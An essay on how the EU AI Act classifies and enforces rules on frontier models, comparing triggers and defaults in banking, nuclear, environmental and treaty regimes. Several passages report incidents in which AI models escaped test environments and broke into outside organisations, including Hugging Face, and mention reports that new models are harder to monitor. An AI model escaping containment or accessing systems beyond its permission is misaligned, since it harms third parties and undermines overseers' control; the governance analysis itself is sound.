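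A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has to act sooner, because an action to annul an EU decision normally has to reach the court within about two months.

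The Commission reads the Act as placing a small model in the stricter class as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even without a designation. But the Commission also treats compute as the only measure that currently triggers the duty to notify. The developer of such a model could therefore be subject to all the stricter duties without having to tell anyone that they apply.

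### Two models in 2027

The table follows two invented models. Model A is the one from the compute example, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer contests the classification. Model B was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither its developer nor the Commission has yet concluded that it is among the most advanced. The law fixes the two-week limit, the start of the duties and the six-month wait. The other dates are assumptions.

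| Date | Model A, above the threshold | Model B, below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer settles its training plan and learns that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | In development |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission; the developer includes its rebuttal | In development |
| 1 February | Training starts | In development |
| 1 March | Training passes 10^25 FLOP and the stricter duties begin | The developer releases the model under the ordinary duties |
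| 10 May | The Commission decides on the rebuttal | The panel votes to issue an alert |
| 2 August | No further step | The Commission designates the model and informs the developer, and the stricter duties begin |
| 2 February 2028 | No further step | First day on which the developer may request a reassessment |

If the Commission rejects Model A's rebuttal on 10 May, the duties continue. If it accepts, the developer has complied with them for 70 days without needing to. Model B is on the market for 154 days before the stricter duties begin. If the Commission took an extra year over each decision, Model A would be under the duties throughout that year, while Model B would stay on the market without them.

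The start date for Model A is somewhat debatable. In its FAQ, the European Commission says the duties begin when the model meets the compute threshold, which would be 1 March. But its guidelines require developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, beginning with the main training run. A cautious developer would have its risk assessment and security in place by 1 February.

Article 52 provides for reassessment only of designated models. If Model A's developer loses its rebuttal, it therefore has no comparable right to try again later, even if frontier models have become far more capable than Model A.

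### The first enforcement steps

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, so for about ten months nobody could have issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a special meeting on 9 October and a regular one on 23 November, which was the panel's first in person. By then the experts had contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic and were still deciding what their initial work on cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control should cover. The Commission's account does not mention any alerts.

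Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the Commission classifies models. The Commission must publish and update a list of models in the stricter class, subject to trade secret protection, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the rebuttals it accepts. If a large model is missing from the list, the Commission may have accepted its developer's rebuttal, or the developer may never have notified the Commission.

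The best-documented enforcement steps of 2026 began with incidents and had little to do with the threshold. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. In July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

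The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic when Reuters published *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) on 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is 3% for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

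| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| By 21 September | The Commission has sent its first formal requests for information to developers |
| October | It sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| November | It asks both companies for further details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January |

Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,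 2026).

After Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission was therefore still at the first formal stage of the inquiry four months after gaining its powers. That may not be slow for a new authority with a complicated case, but it is slow by the industry's standards, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

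### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best legal defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, by OpenAI's own account.

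The Commission takes a wider view and told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. The notification rule supports this view, because it would be strange to require notice before training ends if the Act did not cover a model until its release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

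Whether the Act covered each model's testing probably depends on whether the company later released the model. The guidelines treat every stage of development, before and after release, as part of the life of a single model. If a company later released the model that broke out, the Commission can therefore argue that the Act already applied during testing. If the company never released it, the exclusion for research is a much stronger defence.

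The European Commission says in its FAQ that a developer can place a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A research model that writes a company's commercial code, or helps train the model the company sells, might meet that description, but a model that only took tests would not.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Gori described the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that does damage before it is sold. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU market, but that remedy achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin added that a company can simply say it has shut the model down and now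 uses another. Pandit suggested restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem, which would address the next incident more directly.

The presumptive trigger's starting point will remain uncertain until a court decides. In the timeline, Model A's duties begin on 1 March, when the model is still in training. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to enforce those duties until the developer releases the model, which would remove much of the benefit of an early trigger.

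### Automatic classification, discretionary enforcement

Because of the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to find the largest models, test them or prove that they are dangerous before the duties apply. The developer knows how much computing power it used and has to report it. The developer also has most of the evidence about what the model can do, so it makes sense to give it the burden of producing that evidence. The duties begin even if the Commission is short of staff or would rather avoid an argument with a powerful company.

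These duties impose a moderate cost on developers whose models are harmless. Evaluation, incident reporting and good security are expensive, but they don't prevent a company from training or selling its model, and most frontier developers already do some version of all three. A sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for duties of this kind.

But the presumption has only one threshold, with no higher one at which a model would face an outside audit or a halt. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level therefore did not move the model into a stricter class under EU law. The general duty to reduce systemic risk should require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but someone has to judge how much stronger those safeguards need to be.

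The presumption also depends on developers' own estimates of their compute. The guidelines let them choose the estimation method, and a company just under the threshold has an incentive to choose one that gives a low figure. Modified models are another weak point. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model takes far less compute. Designation is meant to cover models that the compute rule does not, but someone must first notice the model, and the Commission must then decide to designate it.

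Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results. The second request may matter more, because a developer that falsely reports compute below the threshold would not trigger the presumption.

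The Commission has discretion at every step of enforcement. It can request information, evaluate a model, request safeguards or a recall, and impose a fine, but no test result or incident obliges it to move from one step to the next. Its guidelines describe a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". For developers that follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the code. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

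It makes sense to treat classification and enforcement differently. Classification depends mostly on one number, but to find a breach, the Commission has to judge whether a company's risk assessment was good enough, and two competent experts could disagree about that. Enforcement also has much heavier consequences. A wrongly ordered recall disrupts every business that relies on the model, while a developer whose model is wrongly put in the stricter class does some unnecessary testing. A fine is a punishment, so the company should have a chance to defend itself first.

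The presumption moves the Commission's forbearance from classification to enforcement. The Commission has reasons to hold back. Both companies are American, and the EU has been trying to win the US government's support for a global agreement on AI. The legal deadlines are also unlikely to make it act quickly. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, with each of six investigative steps restarting the clock, up to a limit of ten years. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers were sufficient but that the AI Office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

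Some breaches take less judgment to establish. Determining whether OpenAI filed a report about RubyGems is easier than judging whether its security was adequate, and the Commission has already done so. The incident happened before the enforcement powers began, but the Commission has said it will enforce with fines against developers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026, which might include one whose report was still missing. For later incidents, the Act could make a missing report automatically trigger an evaluation of the model. The Commission would still have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, but not whether to evaluate the model.

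## Discretion limited by formulas, published reasons and deadlines

The EU's rebuttable presumption is one way to keep a duty from depending on whether officials act. Legislators outside AI have also given officials a formula and required them to explain any departure from it, fixed the response to each type of finding and had exceptions recorded, or specified in law what happens if an agency does nothing. Bank, nuclear and environmental regulators have worked under such rules for a decade or more, which is long enough to see which ones change what officials do.

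### A formula that officials may depart from

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly shareholders' money. National authorities are supposed to make banks hold more capital when lending grows dangerously fast, then lower the requirement in a downturn so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

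The committee's guidance, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), includes a common formula called the buffer guide. An authority first works out the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how many percentage points the ratio of private debt to GDP stands above its long-term trend. For gaps between 2 and 10 points,

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

The guide is zero below that range and 2.5% above it. If debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the suggested rate is 1.25%. At that rate, a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need $1.25 billion in extra capital.

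The authority may choose a rate that differs from the guide. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) calls this "guided discretion", meaning that officials start from the guide and then apply their own judgment to other data. EU law requires each national authority to publish its rate and reasons, along with the gap and the guide, so anyone can see when the rate departs from the guide.

Authorities have normally departed from the guide. Döme and Sigmund found in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European authorities, when setting the buffer, followed neither the Basel guide nor the other indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. How often the rate matched the guide is a poor measure of whether authorities followed it, because both were zero for years in many countries.

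Officials sometimes ignored the guide and set a higher rate than it implied. In November 2017, the Bank of England raised its countercyclical buffer rate to 1% although the British credit-to-GDP gap was far below zero. A long credit boom raises the trend against which the gap is measured, so after 2008 the gap could stay negative for years even where lending was growing quickly again. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises, but an official setting a rate for one country has good reason to look at other indicators too.

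The duty to explain has made inaction visible, but regulators still face few serious consequences for it. When COVID-19 arrived, many countries released their countercyclical capital buffers, the first wide use of the tool in a downturn. Countries that had kept the buffer rate at zero had published their reasons for doing so, but they had no buffer to release.

An AI law could borrow the formula and fix that weakness. Suppose the guide figure for outside testing before release ranged from zero to eight weeks, depending on how far a model's score exceeded a warning threshold. The regulator could choose another period if it published its reasons within 14 days, and the guide figure would apply if it published nothing. The notice period would also have to be shorter than in banking. Banks usually get up to a year's notice of a higher buffer, and an AI developer might have replaced the model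 by then.

### Mehta's buffers for AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (July 2026) proposed adapting the Basel system to AI models that laboratories use internally. Controls would replace capital as the buffers. Examples include isolating a model from outside networks, restricting its tools, slowing its rollout or requiring an independent audit. The strictest controls would apply to the laboratories whose failure would do the most damage.

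The counterpart of the credit gap is a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the total "compute-at-risk" of the leading laboratories is rising. The slope of scores on standard agent benchmarks and the number of models crossing danger thresholds announced in advance are faster, supplementary inputs. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but would keep the final say over how much to tighten controls.

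Three other measures determine the controls on each model. Mehta illustrates them with a hypothetical research agent, Model X, which has about 400 users inside a laboratory.

| Measure | How Mehta calculates it | Model X | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training compute × autonomy × reach, with the last two scored from 0 to 1 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
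| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in long tasks, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in training. Its compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10^25 using the best estimates for autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15), which is below the strictest tier. But the laboratory disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do, so Mehta uses the top of the range for each factor, 0.85 and 0.25, which puts the model in the strictest tier. This is a good way to discourage secrecy, and it requires no finding that the laboratory hid anything.

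The testing measure is easier to game. The laboratory's own staff did 1,200 of the 1,680 hours spent attacking Model X, and each staff hour counts as only 0.3 weighted hours. The laboratory could still make up the missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more hours from the same staff, without adding outside testers. A cap on the share of the total that can come from employees would prevent this.

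Model X falls short on all three measures. Until an independent audit was complete, it would lose write access to the software pipeline that feeds the laboratory's products, and the laboratory couldn't add users or tools.

The index averages past data, so it would register a sudden jump in a model's ability late. Mehta therefore adds an automatic trigger that tightens controls at once if a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance, whatever the index's value.

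The index has two problems that the bank version doesn't. Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so if every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous, their scores and the index's main input would stay the same. The index also measures how fast AI is progressing, so controls would relax when progress slowed, even though a model that can break into a company's network could still do so. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but only the extra layer tied to the index should relax.

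Mehta's proposal is untested, and for now its treatment of missing information is more useful than its numbers. Mehta describes the weights and limits as illustrative, ran no experiments, and gives no formula comparable to the straight line from 2 to 10 points for turning the index into a suggested level of control. Mehta also concedes that the measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. The two American agencies that would run the system, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and the standards institute's AI centre, have no power to demand the reports.

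### Set responses and signed exceptions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits discretion at a different point. Since 2000, it has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to watch each reactor. Inspection findings and performance statistics are coloured Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing seriousness. The colours determine the reactor's column in the matrix, and each column has a set response. The accompanying table summarises the May 2026 rules from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), alongside an invented version for AI.

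| Column | What puts a reactor there | NRC's response | Invented AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green findings, or White ones the operator found itself | Routine inspection | No score near a threshold: routine tests |
| 2 | Other White findings | An extra inspection | A score close to a threshold: a government laboratory repeats the test |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection | A threshold crossed: outside audit |
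| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | A site-wide inspection and a letter recording what the operator must fix | Two thresholds crossed, or a failed audit: no wider release until the developer fixes listed faults |
| 5 | NRC no longer trusts the operator to protect the public | Shutdown order | The regulator no longer trusts the safeguards: halt |

The table leaves more to judgment as the consequences become more severe. In column 4, the letter is compulsory but stronger orders are optional, and no combination of colours puts a reactor in column 5.

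A regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can depart from the required response, but it must write a memo setting out that response, the one it prefers and why. The head of reactor regulation must agree, the agency's top staff official must approve, and the five commissioners must be told. The NRC then publishes the memo and reviews whether to change the rules in light of the case.

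The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 departures between 2000 and March 2021, a small number for about 100 reactors over two decades. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it. Seven of the 17 renewed or extended an earlier departure, so the imbalance is smaller when counting separate decisions, with ten to increase oversight and six to reduce it.

Most of the increases dealt with problems that the colours did not capture well, such as contaminated groundwater at Indian Point and slowly degrading concrete at Seabrook. The reductions were more mixed. At Waterford in 2006, a Red statistic required the column 4 response, but NRC's own analysis rated the risk Green, so it applied column 1. At Browns Ferry in 2010, inspectors were too busy to finish a follow-up inspection in time, and NRC kept the three reactors in column 3 while the inspectors caught up. An AI regulator would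 probably face many cases like Browns Ferry. A published memo at least shows that the reason was workload, not plant safety.

The last departure on the list is a reduction at Monticello in February 2015, and the NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* reports none in 2023. Part of the decline may be due to a rule change. In several early departures, the NRC kept a closer watch on plants that had just recovered from serious problems, and it later rewrote the rules to allow this without a memo.

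When a colour rating determines the response, an inaccurate rating can lead to the wrong response. In April 2002, NRC presented an assessment that rated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio among the best in the country for the preceding year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaign group. Corrosion had meanwhile eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC later judged that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

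Assigning a colour can also be slow. The NRC aims to decide the colour of a potentially serious finding within 255 days, and it missed that target for three findings in 2023. That is too slow for frontier AI, so an AI version would need a provisional colour within days, and the response would start from that colour.

The matrix has also become more lenient through rule changes rather than exceptions. Three White findings in the same area of performance used to put a reactor in column 3. In June 2025, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed that White findings no longer add up in this way, and that those an operator found itself not count at all. Gavrilas was then the official who approved departures. The staff pointed out that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015. President Trump had also ordered the agency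 in May to revise the process and "reduce unnecessary burdens".

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that the commissioners acted on the proposals in January 2026, and that three of the five approved some parts and rejected others. The changes are now in the rules. Two months after the January votes, the commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with related changes, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

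These changes may be reasonable. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in column 1 for 2025 and the other five were in column 2. But fewer inspections will tend to produce fewer findings, so a column 1 rating will be weaker evidence of safety than before. An AI law that copies the matrix should require the regulator to publish its reasons for changing the tests or the scoring, as well as for individual exceptions.

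### What happens if the agency does nothing

Published reasons are of little use when an agency never decides. For example, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, recounts that the agency missed the deadline, was sued, and issued the rules under court order in three stages between 1980 and 1982. Courts had trouble enforcing even the deadlines they had set themselves. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed a series of missed deadlines and complained that EPA wanted two more years "on the most shallow showing".

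Congress lost patience and amended the law in 1984. It set new deadlines and attached what lawyers call hammers to the most important ones. As *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* explains, if EPA missed such a deadline, strict rules already written into the statute would take effect. The biggest hammer banned burying hazardous waste or otherwise disposing of it on land. The ban applied to one group of wastes at a time, on dates from 1986 to 8 May 1990, unless EPA had by then set standards for treating the waste before disposal.

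Before 1984, a company that produced hazardous waste was better off if EPA never finished its rules. After that, the hammer meant the company could lose its means of disposal if EPA was late, which gave it a strong reason to want the rules on time.

The deadlines backed by statutory defaults mostly worked. EPA issued its rules for small producers of waste on 24 March 1986, a week before the statutory defaults would have applied, and signed the last of the main land-disposal standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the final ban. The default for the middle groups of waste was weaker because it still allowed disposal at better-equipped landfills when no treatment was practical, and EPA used this leeway to leave many of those wastes until the end.

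The same law also set deadlines without hammers. Congress gave EPA 15 months to decide whether to list 17 other types of waste as hazardous, but nothing happened automatically if the agency was late. The Environmental Defense Fund sued in 1989 over decisions that were still missing, and in 1994 the parties were still agreeing on a timetable. The results were very different from those under the deadlines with hammers, though the listing decisions may also have been harder or less urgent.

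Hammers have drawbacks. By 1991, according to Hill, the waste programme was working almost exclusively on the 1984 requirements, so it would have had little capacity to deal with a danger that Congress had not foreseen. Haste can also produce bad rules. A federal appeals court struck down part of the final land-disposal rule in 1992. And an agency can avoid a hammer by issuing a weak standard on time, since the default takes effect only if the agency misses the deadline.

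The Clean Air Act sorts areas with too much ozone into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme, and sets a deadline for each class to meet the standard. Most areas that miss the deadline move to a stricter class "by operation of law". A move from Moderate to Serious halves the emissions level at which a plant counts as a major source, from 100 tons a year to 50, so more businesses need strict permits. But the move happens only after EPA finds that the area missed its deadline. EPA has six months to make that finding, and the law sets no consequence for taking longer.

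EPA has sometimes taken years to find that an area missed its deadline. St. Louis, a Moderate area, had until November 1996 to meet the standard, so the finding was due in May 1997. EPA made it in March 2001, after the Sierra Club had sued and a court had set a date. EPA then tried to give the area more time, lost in court again, and moved St. Louis to the Serious class in January 2003. Less than four months later, it declared that the area met the standard. More recent delays have been shorter. In October 2022, EPA reclassified areas whose deadline had passed in August 2021, about eight months after the findings were due.

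The phrase "by operation of law" therefore made the consequence automatic, but EPA still controlled the trigger and had reasons to wait, including the political pressures that slow bank supervisors. Congress could have written that an area counts as having missed its deadline unless EPA finds otherwise within six months. Air monitors had already recorded the pollution, so this default would have relied on measured data.

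An AI law could set defaults that take effect if the regulator misses a deadline, both for writing standards and for decisions about individual models. Suppose a legislature gives a regulator until 1 July 2027 to set security standards for models that can attack well-defended networks. If there are no standards by then, developers may offer such models only to vetted users. For individual models, an outside audit could start 30 days after a model scores above the threshold on a test, unless the regulator has decided in writing that the model doesn't need one.

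The default that applies if the regulator doesn't act has to be strict enough that developers want the regulator to act, but mild enough that legislators will let it take effect. If a law were due to stop all frontier training on a set date, legislators would probably vote to postpone it. Limiting access to vetted users is a more credible default, since Anthropic voluntarily did much the same with Mythos Preview.

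### How much work each device takes

A new AI regulator will be short of specialists, so it matters what each device needs before a duty can begin.

| Device | Work needed first | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Basel buffer | Calculate a gap from existing statistics, then choose a rate and explain it | The old rate stays |
| Mehta's buffers | Estimate each model's autonomy and reach, weigh the testing and run a test suite | Old controls stay, unless a model crosses a danger threshold |
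| Action Matrix | Inspect the site and colour each finding | The reactor stays in its column |
| Clean Air Act reclassification | Compare monitor readings with the standard and publish a finding | The area stays in its class |
| 1984 hammer | None, because the strict rule is already in the statute | The strict rule applies |

Among the devices that require skilled work, the buffer requires the least, but only because national statistics offices already collect the data. No office collects comparable figures on AI models. Mehta's version would be the hardest to run with a small team, because staff would have to score every important model and rescore it whenever its reach changed.

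The Action Matrix looks simple once the findings exist, but producing them takes thousands of inspection hours for each reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If there are too few inspectors to find a reactor's fault, that reactor looks the same as a safe one. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven of the NRC's offices at plants were less than 90% staffed in 2025. A government shutdown late that year also left the agency short of its target for completing routine inspections. Hiring would not solve the problem quickly, since specialised inspectors take 18 months to two years to qualify, according to an NRC presentation.

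A hammer is the only device in the table that becomes stricter when the regulator falls behind. This protects the public when the regulator is short of staff, but it may also leave harmless models under a strict default for months. The statute should therefore let a developer ask for a decision and give the regulator a short deadline to answer. If the regulator misses that deadline, the duty should continue, but the developer should be able to take its evidence to an independent reviewer. Otherwise a government could restrict a company indefinitely by leaving the regulator's posts empty.

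## Triggers between states: votes, vetoes and defaults

A court can order a slow regulator to act, and a legislature can write a strict rule that applies if the regulator misses its deadline. Nobody has that power over an international council of governments, so if the members can't agree on whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, the default outcome applies and may last for years.

Governments on a council have many reasons not to vote. A delegate may have to wait for instructions from home. A country with no AI industry gains little by publicly opposing the United States or China, so it may abstain or stay away. The government whose company built the model will probably have a seat, or allies who do. If a decision needs a fixed number of votes in favour, each abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against.

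In a council of n states where a decision needs m votes, the smallest group that can block it has

n − m + 1

members. Suppose a council has 20 members and needs 14 votes to halt a training run. Seven states can prevent the halt just by not voting for it. Now suppose that a test result starts the halt and the council needs 14 votes to stop it. Seven states can then keep the halt in force, again without voting. The required majority is the same under both rules, but silence helps opposite sides.

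### Two rules for inspecting a suspect site

Negotiators of two arms-control treaties in the 1990s chose opposite defaults. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Preparations for the inspection begin in the meantime.

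Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve it. The council has 96 hours to decide.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 of 41 | 30 of 51 |
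| Smallest group that can prevent an inspection | 31 (76% of the council) | 22 (43%) |
| Smallest group that can guarantee one | 11 | 30 |

Suppose that on each council 15 states want an inspection, 10 oppose it and the rest say nothing. The chemical inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear inspection would not.

The chemical rule favours inspection even more than the table suggests, because neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. If both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so nine of those members can guarantee that it goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

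Small changes to the number of votes required also matter. The negotiators of the nuclear treaty had planned to let a simple majority of 26 approve an inspection, but they raised the figure to 30 to satisfy China. That cut the smallest blocking group from 26 to 22. They also made inspections hard to stop once under way by reversing the default. After the inspectors send their first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it.

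The nuclear treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The chemical convention has been in force since 1997, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes a request may have to reveal intelligence, and it invites a request against itself in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it. The council reviews afterwards whether the request was abusive and may consider making the requesting state pay. When governments suspected Syria of using chemical weapons, they relied on other kinds of investigation.

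The favourable default was of no use because it applies only after one state has formally accused another. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting a test result, or the staff of an international laboratory, start the process, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

### A default that protected a fine of zero

EU governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. When a country goes over the limit, the European Commission recommends the next step and the other countries' finance ministers vote on it. In November 2003, the Commission recommended moving France and Germany to the last stage before sanctions. Each could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The ministers did not reach the majority they needed and put both procedures on hold.

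The Commission went to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that the ministers had no right to put the procedures on hold in the way they did. But the court would not treat the ministers' failure to reach a majority as a decision it could annul, and it could not vote in their place.

In 2011, after the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU reversed the default for fining countries that use the euro. A fine recommended by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. To block a fine on Spain in 2016, at least 10 of the other 18 euro countries, with at least 65% of those 18 countries' population, would have had to vote against it.

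In July 2016, the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which obliged the Commission to make a recommendation about fines. The normal fine was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission could recommend less if a country gave good reasons, and it recommended zero for both. Because of the reversed default, ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to reject that recommendation.

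The EU had moved the discretion from the ministers' vote to the Commission's proposal, where the same political pressures applied. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if a halt took effect automatically once a director-general recommended it, because states could press the director-general not to recommend one. It would be safer to have a published test result trigger the duty to halt, and to require anyone who wants a milder response to win a vote for it.

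### Sanctions that no veto could stop

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, which became known as snapback, that made restoring the sanctions the default. If a party to the deal complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

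A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so one permanent member could ordinarily have blocked a resolution to reimpose the sanctions. Under snapback, a permanent member could bring them back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom made their complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option to restore UN sanctions expired. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

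The procedure prevented Russia and China from blocking the decision, but they disputed the result. They argued that the three European countries' complaint was invalid because those countries had not followed the deal's own process for settling disputes and had broken its terms themselves. UN sanctions depend on governments to enforce them, and two of Iran's most important partners now had a legal argument for not doing so.

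The United States had tried to use snapback earlier, in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a party and so could not complain, and the sanctions stayed off. The dispute was only about who could trigger the default, not what the default was.

An AI agreement should therefore say exactly who may start an escalation and whether a state keeps that right after withdrawing. It could also require better evidence than snapback did. Iran's accusers only had to notify the Council that they believed Iran was in serious breach, without waiting for inspectors to confirm it. That made the procedure fast but easy to dismiss as political. A result from a laboratory that every member had accepted in advance would be harder to dismiss, although a government could still claim that the test was faulty.

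### Rulings with nobody to hear the appeal

Before 1995, a country that lost an international trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because adopting a ruling required consensus. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the country that won, agree to reject it, which makes adoption almost automatic.

But either side can appeal first, and the ruling has no effect until the appeal is over. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and appointing them still requires consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members ended. A country that loses can now appeal to a body that can't hear the case, which leaves the ruling suspended indefinitely. Indonesia did this in 2022, after the EU won a case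 against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead.

One government disabled the rule for adopting rulings, without changing it, by refusing to fill the posts it depended on. An AI treaty with an automatic trigger would have the same weakness if every member had to approve the people who run the tests or hear the appeals. Two simple clauses would help, one letting officials stay in office until their successors arrive and the other letting a finding take effect if nobody decides the appeal within, say, 60 days.

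### Who measures and who decides in the AI proposals

In September 2026, Canada and other countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026). A binding global agreement is therefore unlikely soon, although several have been proposed.

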